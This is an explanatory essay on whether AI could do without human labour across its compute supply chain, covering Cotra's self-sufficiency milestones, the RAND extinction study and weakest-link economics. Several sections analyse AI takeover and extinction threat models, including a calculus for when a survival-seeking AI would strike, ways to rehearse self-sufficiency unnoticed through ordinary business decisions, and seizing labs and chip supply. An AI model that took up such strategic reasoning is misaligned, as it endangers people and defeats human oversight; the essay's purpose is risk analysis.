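# Weakest-link reasoning about automation of the AI compute supply chain

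## The production chain behind AI and what independence from people would mean

Weakest-link reasoning about the AI supply chain holds that AI will need human labour until every stage of the *AI production chain* can continue without it. This chain includes everything it takes to make, power and run AI hardware. An AI model is a very large file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. The computers that run the largest models contain specialised chips, wear out, and stand in buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city. People mine and refine the raw materials for these computers, operate the factories that make them, and repair the turbines that generate their electricity.

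### From ore to a running model

*Machine Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026), an online atlas by the mapping group Globaia, plots the AI production chain as 109 points across 15 countries. A single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply at 32 of those points. Six stages describe the chain well enough for most purposes: mining, refining, chip factories, toolmakers, power and data centres.

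Mining supplies quartz, copper, iron ore, tin, germanium and rare earths. Some of these come from very few places. The high-purity quartz used in making silicon ingots comes largely from one town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Mines also need electricity, fuel and heavy machinery, which itself contains steel, copper and electronics.

Refining turns what the mines produce into materials pure enough for chips: polysilicon, industrial gases such as neon, and light-sensitive coatings called photoresists. At the end of this stage, firms grow silicon into ingots and slice them into thin discs called wafers. Refiners depend on the mines, a great deal of power, and sometimes industries unrelated to computing. Ukrainian steel mills, for instance, long supplied the neon for the lasers that print chips.

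Chip factories, or fabs, put circuits on the wafers. The OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain* describes a cycle that the fab repeats for each layer of the chip: polish the wafer, deposit a film, coat it with resist, expose it to patterned light, etch it, implant ions and strip the resist. Other plants then cut the wafer into separate chips, package them and test them. Design also belongs to this stage, though it happens on computers in offices, and it accounts for about half of the value added in the semiconductor industry. A fab needs wafers, gases, chemicals, ultra-pure water, steady power and machines that its owner does not know how to build.

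Those machines come from the toolmakers. ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, is the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet scanners, which print the finest circuits. In each scanner, a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce the light. ASML depends on Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the lasers. Four other companies sell most of the remaining equipment. The scanners themselves contain chips, so toolmakers also buy from the industry they equip.

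The power stage includes power plants, fuel, transformers and the grid. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Developers who cannot get a grid connection fast enough install gas turbines on site. No other stage can operate without electricity, and the power stage in turn needs the copper, steel and control electronics that the other stages supply.

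Developers use the chips in data centres, first to train a model, which means having it learn patterns from data, and then to run it each time somebody uses it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, costs about 32 billion dollars and takes a few thousand construction workers around two years to build. A standard rack, a little over two metres tall, holds 72 processors and uses more than 100 kilowatts, so the building needs pumps, chillers and liquid coolant to remove the heat.

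The stages therefore feed one another in loops, and none of them can replace another. A surplus of wafers does not help a data centre that lacks transformers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) likewise finds that control of the chain concentrates at stages that are not interchangeable. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) concludes that one has to judge dependence stage by stage; a second chip designer, for example, adds little security if both designers rely on the same foundry or packaging line. Both works are about companies and states that depend on each other, but the structure is the same when the question is whether machines depend on people.

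### Self-sufficient AI

"Doing without people" can mean several things, so forecasts that seem to contradict each other sometimes just use different meanings. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), posted on 5 January on Ajeya Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines it strictly. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, was responding to claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived. She thought the term "AGI" was too vague to be worth much argument.

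Her replacement is a population of AI systems and the physical infrastructure that sustains it: the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots to build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human dropped dead, where "indefinitely" means until growth runs into hard physical limits. She uses everyone's sudden death as a test and does not forecast it. The test rules out all human help at once, both mental and manual, so only what already exists that day counts.

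Cotra cites an earlier definition by Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, as similar. According to Coinlive, Buterin wrote on X that AGI is AI powerful enough to carry on civilisation by itself if all humans disappeared one day and it had been loaded into robot bodies. An important difference is that Buterin assumes the robot bodies exist and asks only whether the AI is clever enough to use them. Cotra's definition requires that the robots and machinery already exist, or that the AI can build them before the power fails.

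So an AI that is capable of every task in the chain may still fail her test. In her example, people still build and maintain power plants even though an AI operating robots could do it. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build and deploy the robots fast enough to save the grid it runs on, though she allows that it might find a creative way out. An AI may also be less capable than it seems. An earlier essay on the AI Impacts blog points out that robot hands as good as human ones would not bring human skills with them, and that an AI which had never run its own supply chain would be gambling on untested abilities.

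Wide deployment of AI does not guarantee independence from people either. If AI does part of every job in a factory but a person still has to finish each one, the factory stops when its staff leave for good. The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects roughly this division of work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee discussed a future in which machines do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and the employer hires somebody for the rest.

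Cotra and Lee disagree about how far deployment would lag behind capability. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because chipmakers and AI companies have strong incentives to automate their own work. Lee's counterexample is Starship, whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed to him ready to spread everywhere six years ago. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he knows of no missing technical breakthrough that held them back. The comparison is imperfect because delivering lunch has thinner margins than making AI chips, but it does show that a working machine can take years to be widely adopted. The disagreement over deployment partly explains why Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is fifty.

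Survival without growth is an even weaker condition. To avoid powering down, AI systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the equipment that keeps them running. Cotra expects that they could multiply at first by running more copies on existing hardware, for example by distilling themselves into smaller models, but that such software gains would run out. After that they would need more quartz, wafers, buildings and power plants, and over the long run new raw materials and protection against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

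Because chips wear out, an AI population would need the same industries to survive for decades as to grow, though at a lower rate of output. AI Impacts gives the lifetime of a graphics processor, the usual AI chip, as about five to seven years. At that rate, keeping the number of chips level means replacing 14 to 20 per cent of them every year. An AI population could run for a while on its existing equipment, but after that it would need working mines, refineries, fabs and toolmakers to supply replacements.

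### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency is a yes-or-no condition, but a sector reaches it gradually. In a later 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra identified three milestones along the way. All three depend on the share of output a sector would lose if all the people in it stopped work. Only one of them, parity, also compares that loss with the share the sector would lose if its machines stopped.

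Farming shows why these are separate quantities. Tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters have multiplied yields, and Cotra reckons that giving them up would cut output by well over 90 per cent. Removing the farmers would still cut it by 100 per cent, as it would have in the year 1000, because nobody would operate the machines. The two losses add up to far more than 100 per cent because people and machines make each other more productive.

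| Milestone | The first point at which... | Loss from removing people |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | machines alone produce any output at all | below 100% |
| Parity | removing the AIs slows the sector more than removing the people | smaller than the loss from removing the AIs |
| Supremacy | removing the people raises output | below zero |

By this measure, farming has not even reached adequacy. Production in a sector that had just reached it would still collapse without people, but not to zero. Cotra thinks outsiders could easily miss the point when a sector reaches adequacy, because nobody hands work over to machines that can barely do it.

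Parity leaves a lot for people to do. If a sector lost 70 per cent of its output without its AIs and 60 per cent without its people, it would be past parity but still depend heavily on people. Cotra had earlier defined the full automation of AI research as the point where dismissing a leading company's whole technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25 per cent, and she now places that somewhat beyond parity. Her example of supremacy is chess, where a computer alone wins more games per dollar than a computer with a human partner, who at best defers to it on every move. Buterin defines superintelligence in nearly the same way and also uses chess as an example.

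Cotra notes that supremacy across the whole AI production chain lies well past self-sufficiency. Adequacy can fall short of self-sufficiency, because machines that produced some chips without human help would meet the definition even if they couldn't maintain the chip stock. If they replaced 5 per cent of the stock a year while 14 per cent or more wore out, the AI population would shrink, reducing the workforce that runs the factories.

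### The weakest-link claim and why it matters

The claim is that if one stage of the chain stops without people, all of AI eventually stops too, however automated the other stages have become. For example, mines, refineries, fabs, toolmakers and data centres might all run unattended while repairing the power grid still took human crews. Average automation across the six stages would look close to complete, but without those crews the grid would eventually fail and the other five stages would stop. AI could therefore do without people only when the last stage could, and the average gives little information about when that would be.

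What counts as a stage of the chain is partly a choice. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly serve AI from the rest of the economy. A wider boundary includes more jobs, any of which could be the weakest link.

The claim matters most for judging the risk of human extinction. AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy their own supply of power and chips, and the AI Impacts essay calls this suicide. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, reported a related conclusion in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change as means of extinction, and concluded that an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems,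 the ability to win human help and stay hidden, and the ability to keep operating without people. It would need the last because some people would survive the collapse of society, and the AI would have to take further action to kill them when nobody was left to maintain its machines.

Dependence on people is thus a physical obstacle that would remain even if attempts to give AI systems safe goals had failed. But it would deter only an AI that cared about its own future and understood what it depended on, and AI Impacts concedes that an AI without long-term goals might not care. Dependence also does not rule out a loss of control that stops short of extinction. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while humans still did key physical work for them, and she warns against delaying safety measures until self-sufficiency is obvious.

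Even so, outsiders could watch for self-sufficiency. AI Impacts argues that it is much easier to tell whether an AI is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid than whether it is lying about its goals. If the weakest-link claim is right, the stage to watch is the one where automation is furthest behind.

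## The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning that leads from the weakest link to human safety has six steps:

1. An AI with long-term goals needs its hardware to keep running, and needs new hardware as the old wears out.
2. Every stage of the AI production chain is necessary for that.
3. At least one stage cannot run without people.
4. So an AI that removed people would bring about its own end too.
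5. So an AI that plans well has reason not to remove people until machines can run the last such stage alone.
6. So the least automated stage is the one to watch.

Steps 1 to 4 describe a dependence that holds whatever the AI believes. Step 5 adds that the AI wants to last, knows what it needs to last, and acts on that knowledge. Step 6 adds that the stage that looks least automated today will be the last to do without people. Any of these claims can be wrong while the others are right. For example, an AI might depend completely on grid crews and kill them anyway, or it might wait years for the last stage to be automated while observers watched a different one.

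### Dependence

AI Impacts argues for the first four steps in a post answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on extinction by AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose such a conflict, because the AI would shut down some time after the people who kept it running had died.

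The post's best evidence for step 3 is that much of chipmakers' knowledge is local and unwritten. Engineers pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have had trouble copying it. An AI that had read everything published on semiconductors would still lack part of what it needed. This is a strong reason to believe step 3 today, but it gives little reason to think the step will always hold. Engineers learned their craft by trial and error, and an AI with capable robots and a working factory could presumably do the same.

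The other steps have gaps too. Chips last for years, so the AI would outlive the workers for a while, and stockpiles could lengthen that time. Step 2 is true of today's way of making computers, but simpler hardware might need fewer stages. Step 4 holds only if "removing people" includes the people who do the work. An AI that killed most of humanity and forced or paid the rest to carry on would not be ending itself. The dependence protects only the human requirement, the people without whom the chain would stop, who could number far fewer than eight billion.

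### Whether a capable AI would wait

Step 5 holds only if the AI cares about the future. The usual reason for expecting an AI to kill people is instrumental convergence, the idea that nearly any long-term goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, which people also want. AI Impacts uses this idea to answer the objection that an AI might have no long-term goals. An AI without them would have little reason to spare its workforce, but it would also have much less reason to attack anyone.

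That answer works only for an AI that kills to gain power. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), many AI researchers worry less about an AI that decides to end humanity than about people, nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries. A sect that wanted everybody dead would not need its AI to survive the attack, so the AI's dependence on electricity workers would not deter the sect.

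An AI can also overestimate its own abilities. It might have studied every manual on grid repair, never have fixed a transformer, and still rate itself as competent, so it would not know that it was gambling on untested skills. Such an AI might, however, fail at the killing before it got to maintenance. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon University professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares automated work on viruses to building Lego without instructions. Temperature, sequence and environment all have to be right, and one misplaced piece ruins the result. But a botched attack could still kill a great many people, and an AI that could carry out an attack would not necessarily be able to do the maintenance.

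Some AIs might understand that they depend on people and not care about their own survival. AI Impacts notes that some humans commit murder-suicide and that an AI could too, but treats this as a smaller problem than killing for power. An AI would not need to feel anything like despair to be indifferent to its survival. If its only goal were to stop people from doing something, their deaths would achieve that whether or not the AI kept running afterwards.

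Even an AI that wants to survive may have a reason to hurry. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that humans who have just built one superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, could build another, which could threaten the first. Waiting is therefore a risk for the first AI, and step 5 doesn't account for it.

An AI that cares only about surviving in the long run should compare two of its own estimates. The first, *p*, is the chance that it could run the whole chain without people if it removed them now. The second, *w*, is the chance that it will last, still free to act, until machines can run every stage. It should wait if *w* is larger than *p*, as when *p* is 5 per cent and *w* is 60 per cent. If it then learns that a rival is likely to replace it, and *w* falls to 2 per cent, acting at once becomes the better bet, even though no stage of the chain has changed.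 Overconfidence also favours acting at once because it raises *p*.

So dependence gives an AI a reason to wait. Other reasons could outweigh it, but that seems unlikely to happen often, because an AI that feared rivals would have options that harm it less than killing its own workforce. It could stop people from building the rivals, for instance by taking control of the laboratories and the supply of chips. The pressure to act early is therefore mainly a pressure to seize control.

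### RAND's test of extinction scenarios

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study that Vermeer led and published with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon in May 2025, takes a different approach to dependence. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that the team, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to refute it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

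They examined three threats. They concluded that nuclear weapons would not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Pathogens were harder to rule out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Even a disease that killed 99.9999 per cent would leave about 8,000, enough to recover by that estimate. The team nevertheless judged that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality. The AI would then still have to deal with the communities that isolated themselves in time.

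The third threat was deliberate heating of the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, would leave no habitable place on Earth. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though the team also found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

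The team derived its four requirements for AI-caused extinction from these cases. One requirement is the ability to operate without human maintainers. The pathogen case shows why most clearly, because the maintainers would die as the pandemic spread. By then, according to the report as quoted in The Sociable, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

This argument differs from the one about suicide. AI Impacts gives the AI a reason not to start, while RAND describes an obstacle to finishing that would stop even an AI with no interest in its own survival. But RAND's requirement is easier to meet. An AI that wanted a long future would need the whole production chain, whereas one that only wanted to kill everyone would need power and working machines just until the last survivors were dead. That might take months or years, and existing equipment could perhaps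 last that long.

The heating scenario may not need even that. People would keep the power on while the factories were making the gases, which would go on warming the planet after the AI had stopped running. The Sociable lists the minimum capabilities for this scenario as large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective of extinction, but not operating without people. Vermeer's summary that an AI lacking any one of the four requirements would fail therefore looks too strong for this case. An AI indifferent to its own survival could in principle cause extinction while every stage of the chain still depended on people, if nobody noticed a chemical programme of that size.

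The study also drew criticism for its choice of threats. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory objects that the study gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate. It also doubts that anyone can predict the plans of something much smarter than they are. Both objections weaken the conclusion that extinction would be very hard to bring about. They do less to weaken the requirement that the AI be able to operate without people, because that requirement applies to any method slow enough for the power to fail before the killing is complete.

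Vermeer has since become blunter about predictions of extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes his view that they are "better understood as prophecies", because every one rests on "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would unfold. His complaint also applies to some reassuring arguments. Anyone can test step 3 by visiting a chip factory and counting the jobs that machines can't do, but there is no comparable test for step 5, which predicts the choices of an AI that nobody has built yet.

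### Rehearsal and detection

If step 5 holds, people should also get a warning. An AI that wanted to be sure it could maintain its own supply chain would have to practise first, so AI Impacts expects people to notice. AI Impacts adds that people might even ask for a demonstration, such as a design for von Neumann probes (spacecraft that build copies of themselves from materials they find), and calls this an obviously dangerous request. Cotra similarly argues in Planned Obsolescence that a model trying to take over the world in the near future would be taking steps towards self-sufficiency, and that people could watch for them.

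The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputed the post in a comment beneath it on AI Impacts. He agreed that a power-seeking AI would need the Earth to remain hospitable to humans for more than zero days, and he was interested in how many more. But he thought the post did little to answer that question because it left out how an AI that wanted to solve the difficulties would approach them. As a result, he argued, it overstated several of them and missed "obvious partial mitigations". He suggested imagining a person with as much influence as people might realistically give AI systems within a decade or two, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do to help an AI keep running without humans.

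A finance chief could approve a large stock of spare transformers, choose a site with its own power plant, invest in a robotics supplier, or make contractors write down procedures that only their senior technicians know. Each step has an ordinary business justification, and none would look like a rehearsal. None would make the AI self-sufficient, but together they would reduce what it still had to learn.

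A bigger problem is that companies may run the rehearsal themselves, if they automate as eagerly as Cotra expects. An AI hired to run a fab would practise openly, with its employer's encouragement, and years of good results would show that it could do the job but not what it intended to do with the skill. A narrower version of the post's claim is still useful, which is that an AI would struggle to practise running the whole chain in secret, because mines, fabs and power plants are large and people own them.

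Detection also helps only if somebody can still act on it. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a route to extinction in which an AI takes over a country, builds robotic infrastructure there, and then releases biological weapons. This order is consistent with step 5, since the AI builds its replacement for human labour before releasing the weapons. But the rehearsal takes place on territory the AI already controls. Other governments might see the factories from orbit but be no more able to close them than a rival's weapons plants.

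### Which stage to watch

Even if the AI depends on people and waits, step 6 can still fail, because the stage that is least automated today may not be the last to be fully automated. Suppose, for example, that machines do 40 per cent of the work in mining and gain 20 percentage points a year, while in toolmaking they do 90 per cent and gain one point a year. At those rates, mining would do without people in three years and toolmaking in ten. An observer who watched only mining, because it looked like the weakest link, would raise the alarm seven years early. The observer could also raise the alarm too late, if the stage being watched stalls for some local reason while the AI finds a way around it.

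Progress may also be hard to judge near the end. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots are everywhere, AI does most of the research, and people still do "some tasks here and there". Nobody would be sure how replaceable those last people were. The AI might not know either, which would give it a reason to wait a little longer than necessary if it plans well.

### Extinction and loss of control

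The argument is much stronger against extinction than against a seizure of power. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND publication, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. That definition doesn't require the AI to manage without people. As Cotra concedes, an AI could escape oversight while millions of people still worked in the mines and power plants it depends on.

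Public debate often concerns the narrower outcome of human extinction. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News in September 2026 that he meant "literally everyone on the planet dying". AI's dependence on people is much less reassuring to someone who mainly fears permanent rule by machines.

The Existential Risk Observatory argues that taking control is also much easier than killing everyone. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by its count killed 1,150 people, after which a country of 9 million surrendered. That is about one death per 8,000 inhabitants. The ratio makes conquest look easier than it was, because an invading army was already in the Netherlands, and an AI would need some equivalent force. But the example does show that a conqueror can keep control of people it depends on. Germany used Dutch labour and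 industry throughout the occupation, and this dependence did not enable the Dutch to regain their country.

The Observatory adds that an AI in control could bring about extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. An AI that depended on human workers could then take control early, but extinction would have to wait until the last stage of the chain was automated. How much this delay would help people depends on who decides what happens during it. People who still controlled the chain could slow its automation or shut the AI down, but if an AI were in control, workers might spend those years building the machines that replace them.

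## The mathematics of weakest links

How the stages combine determines whether one stage that still needs people can hold back five automated ones. Economists have three standard formulas for production with several inputs. Two of them make every input indispensable, while in the third, whether every input is indispensable depends on a parameter, σ.

### Three formulas

The simplest formula is fixed proportions, which economists also call a Leontief function. If a finished product needs one unit from each of *n* stages, output equals the smallest of the stages' outputs:

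Y = min(Y₁, Y₂, …, Yₙ)

Suppose a server needs one processor, one cooling plate and one power supply. A factory with 1,000 processors, 1,000 plates and 10 power supplies can finish only ten servers, and buying more processors will not let it finish an eleventh. The formula suits cases where the design fixes how many of each part is needed and there is no time to change it. Over a few months, the AI production chain looks much like this.

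The economist Michael Kremer proposed a formula for work in which a mistake at any one of several tasks can ruin the product. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, each task has a quality *q* between 0 and 1, which one can read as the chance of doing it correctly, and the qualities multiply:

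Y = (value of a perfect product) × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Under the O-ring formula, a process with 100 steps that each go right 99 per cent of the time produces 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of full value. Under fixed proportions, the same steps would produce 99 per cent, because output depends only on the worst step. The O-ring formula suits chipmaking, where a wafer passes through a long series of steps and a fault in any of them can spoil it. A machine that is nearly good enough may be no use, because getting 90 per cent of full value from 100 steps requires each step to succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time.

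Quantity can't make up for quality in this model. The encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* lists as a crucial assumption that several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker. Fixing a bad step also raises output more when the other steps are good. Raising one step's success rate from 50 to 100 per cent adds 40 points of output if the rest of the process works 80 per cent of the time, but only 5 points if it works 10 per cent of the time.

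The most general of the three is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights it is:

Y = (Y₁ʳ + Y₂ʳ + … + Yₙʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily producers can make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another. More exactly, it is the percentage by which they change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 per cent. If power companies raise their ratio of gas to coal by about 20 per cent when coal becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to gas, σ is 2. If they raise it by only 3 per cent, σ is 0.3.

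As σ approaches 0, the CES function approaches the minimum of its inputs. With σ below 1, every input is essential, and even an infinite amount of the others leaves output finite. With σ above 1, producers can do without any single input if they have enough of the rest. When σ is 1, the function becomes a product, like Kremer's. Output is still zero if any input is zero, but a large enough surplus of the others can make up for any smaller shortage. Such a surplus is impossible in Kremer's model because no task can have a quality above 1.

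### Six stages, one of them weak

Suppose five of the six stages produce 100 units each and the sixth produces 1. With σ = 0.5, r is −1 and the formula reduces to Y = 1/(Σ 1/Yᵢ), which is 1/(5/100 + 1), or about 0.95. With σ = 2, r is ½ and the formula becomes Y = (Σ √Yᵢ)², which is 51², or 2,601.

| Change | Output with σ = 0.5 | Output with σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 2,601 |
| Double the five strong stages | 0.98 (+2%) | 5,142 (+98%) |
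| Double the weak stage | 1.82 (+91%) | 2,643 (+2%) |
| Weak stage stops | 0 (−100%) | 2,500 (−4%) |

Only the percentages can be compared across values of σ, because the scale of the formula changes with σ. With σ = 0.5, nearly all the benefit comes from improving the weak stage, and losing that stage reduces output to zero. With σ = 2, the weak stage hardly matters, and losing it reduces output by about 4 per cent. The weakest-link argument therefore holds only if σ between stages is below 1.

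If one stage stops completely, output is zero for any σ below 1, whether it is 0.1 or 0.9. The exact value matters only while the stage is still producing something. If the formula is scaled so that six stages at 100 give an output of 100, cutting one stage to 1 reduces output to about 6 when σ is 0.5, but only to about 39 when σ is 0.9. So a chain could tolerate a badly lagging stage fairly well and still produce nothing if that stage stopped.

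σ between the stages of the AI production chain seems close to zero in the short run, since no stage can replace another. Over decades, engineers might find a way to produce computation that skips a stage, but that would be a different recipe, and σ here describes substitution within a single recipe.

### The task model of Jones and Tonetti

The most detailed use of this mathematics to forecast the effects of AI comes from two Stanford economists. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a CES function of a fixed set of tasks. Either machines or people can do each task:

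Yᵢ = mᵢKᵢ + hᵢLᵢ

Here K is the capital (machines) assigned to task *i*, L is the labour assigned to it, and *m* and *h* are the productivities of machines and people at that task. Firms use whichever is cheaper. Substitution is therefore easy within a task but very limited between tasks, for which the paper sets σ at 0.3.

Their main evidence for a low σ is the large literature on substitution between capital and labour in general. The average estimate in one survey is 0.3, and more recent papers find 0.4 to 0.7. In their model these figures are upper limits on σ, because they include the substitution that occurs when a machine takes over a task. They also point to computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. One would expect this if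 computing power had become abundant while other things stayed scarce.

Other modellers choose higher values. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets σ between research tasks at 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. It cites estimates for computing power and research labour that vary from fixed proportions to easy substitution. Most of the evidence therefore supports the weakest-link argument, although none of these figures measures σ between mines and chip factories.

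Jones and Tonetti first apply the model to the past. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they ask what would have happened to US private business if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of capital and labour combined) up to 2023 would not have happened. This is because better machines make the tasks they already do cheaper, so those tasks become a smaller part of total cost and further improvement in them matters less. In this scenario, capital's share of income falls to almost nothing, compared with an actual 42 per cent in 2023.

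The 87 per cent figure is fragile. It drops to 57 per cent when σ is 0.1. A bigger worry is the measure of automation, which the paper itself calls "heroic". ChatGPT's Deep Research tool listed each sector's tasks and estimated how automated each one was, decade by decade. By this count, the automated share rose from a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. If the true pace was half as fast, the minimum gap between how quickly machines and people improve shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which removes most of the result.

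The model also limits how much output can grow when only some tasks are automated. Software makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP, and with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent. If machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3, but would more than triple with σ at 0.75. With σ at 0.3, even infinite productivity at 95 per cent of all tasks would multiply output only about 3.6 times.

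### Two simulations of the future

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation raises output, some of that output pays for research, and research produces better machines. They run the model at two speeds.

In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 per cent richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060. That is impossible in a real economy, so the result is best read as a sign that growth has exceeded what the model can describe. Growth explodes only when machines have taken over the last weak links. If 3 per cent of tasks are always done by people, growth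 eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

In the slower simulation, the economy that will eventually automate everything and the one that never will are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth statistics would therefore be a poor way to tell whether the last human tasks were about to be automated.

The March text is labelled preliminary, and some of its numbers have since changed. In slides that Jones presented on 1 May 2026, growth in the faster simulation reaches 13 per cent at a point where the March version had 9.6 per cent. A July response to the paper on the blog Bayesian Investor dates the 13 per cent to 2040 and gives σ as 0.2, so there is probably a later draft. The slower simulation has hardly changed.

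Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also uses this mathematics to argue that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, because an attacker only has to break one link while a builder has to strengthen them all. Jones's example is somebody using an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system or a virology lab. The essay has since appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

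### Why averages mislead

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs often start from an exposure index, which scores each task by how well AI could do it and then averages the scores. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, argue that such an index overstates how many workers AI will displace when output depends on the product of task qualities. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes one over, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. A technician who hands three of four tasks to machines can spend the whole day on the fourth, and if the machines do good work, the fourth task is worth more than before. The technician's pay might therefore rise, even though the job would score as 75 per cent exposed.

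The same error would affect a forecast of self-sufficiency. Suppose two chains each have six stages. In the first, machines alone could produce all of the normal output at five stages and none at the sixth. In the second, they could produce 83 per cent of it at every stage. The averages are the same, but without people the first chain would produce nothing, while the second would run at 83 per cent under fixed proportions.

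Averages can also move in jumps. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, even when the machines improve smoothly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find something similar for steps done in sequence. A firm may give AI a step that people do better, because the steps on either side are already automated and leaving the whole run to the machine is more profitable. In their data, AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. The last human tasks in a factory may therefore include some that sit between other human tasks, as well as those that are hardest for a machine. A stage could also show no progress for years and then lose several human tasks at once.

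### Innovation aimed at the bottleneck

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that weak links exist but doubt that they will last. Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that in their model one general stock of ideas improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. In reality, whoever removes a bottleneck stands to make a lot of money, so inventors will concentrate on the tasks that hold back everything else. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, meaning AI labour that grows with investment rather than population.

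Some theory supports the objection. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that get better at a task as they collect data on it. When tasks are complements (σ below 1), firms put more of their capital into the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps advancing. When σ is low, a weak link holds back output more, which gives firms more reason to invest in strengthening it.

Jones and Tonetti reasonably reply that firms have always had this incentive. They already assume that, on average, machines take over tasks with above-average labour costs, yet machines took over only about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. The tasks still left may also be harder. Humans evolved walking, vision and dexterity over millions of years but did not evolve to play chess, so chess is easy to automate and fixing loose cables is difficult. If 19 per cent of tasks are still human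 and the pace stays at 1.7 per cent a year, halving that share takes about 40 years, and the share never reaches zero.

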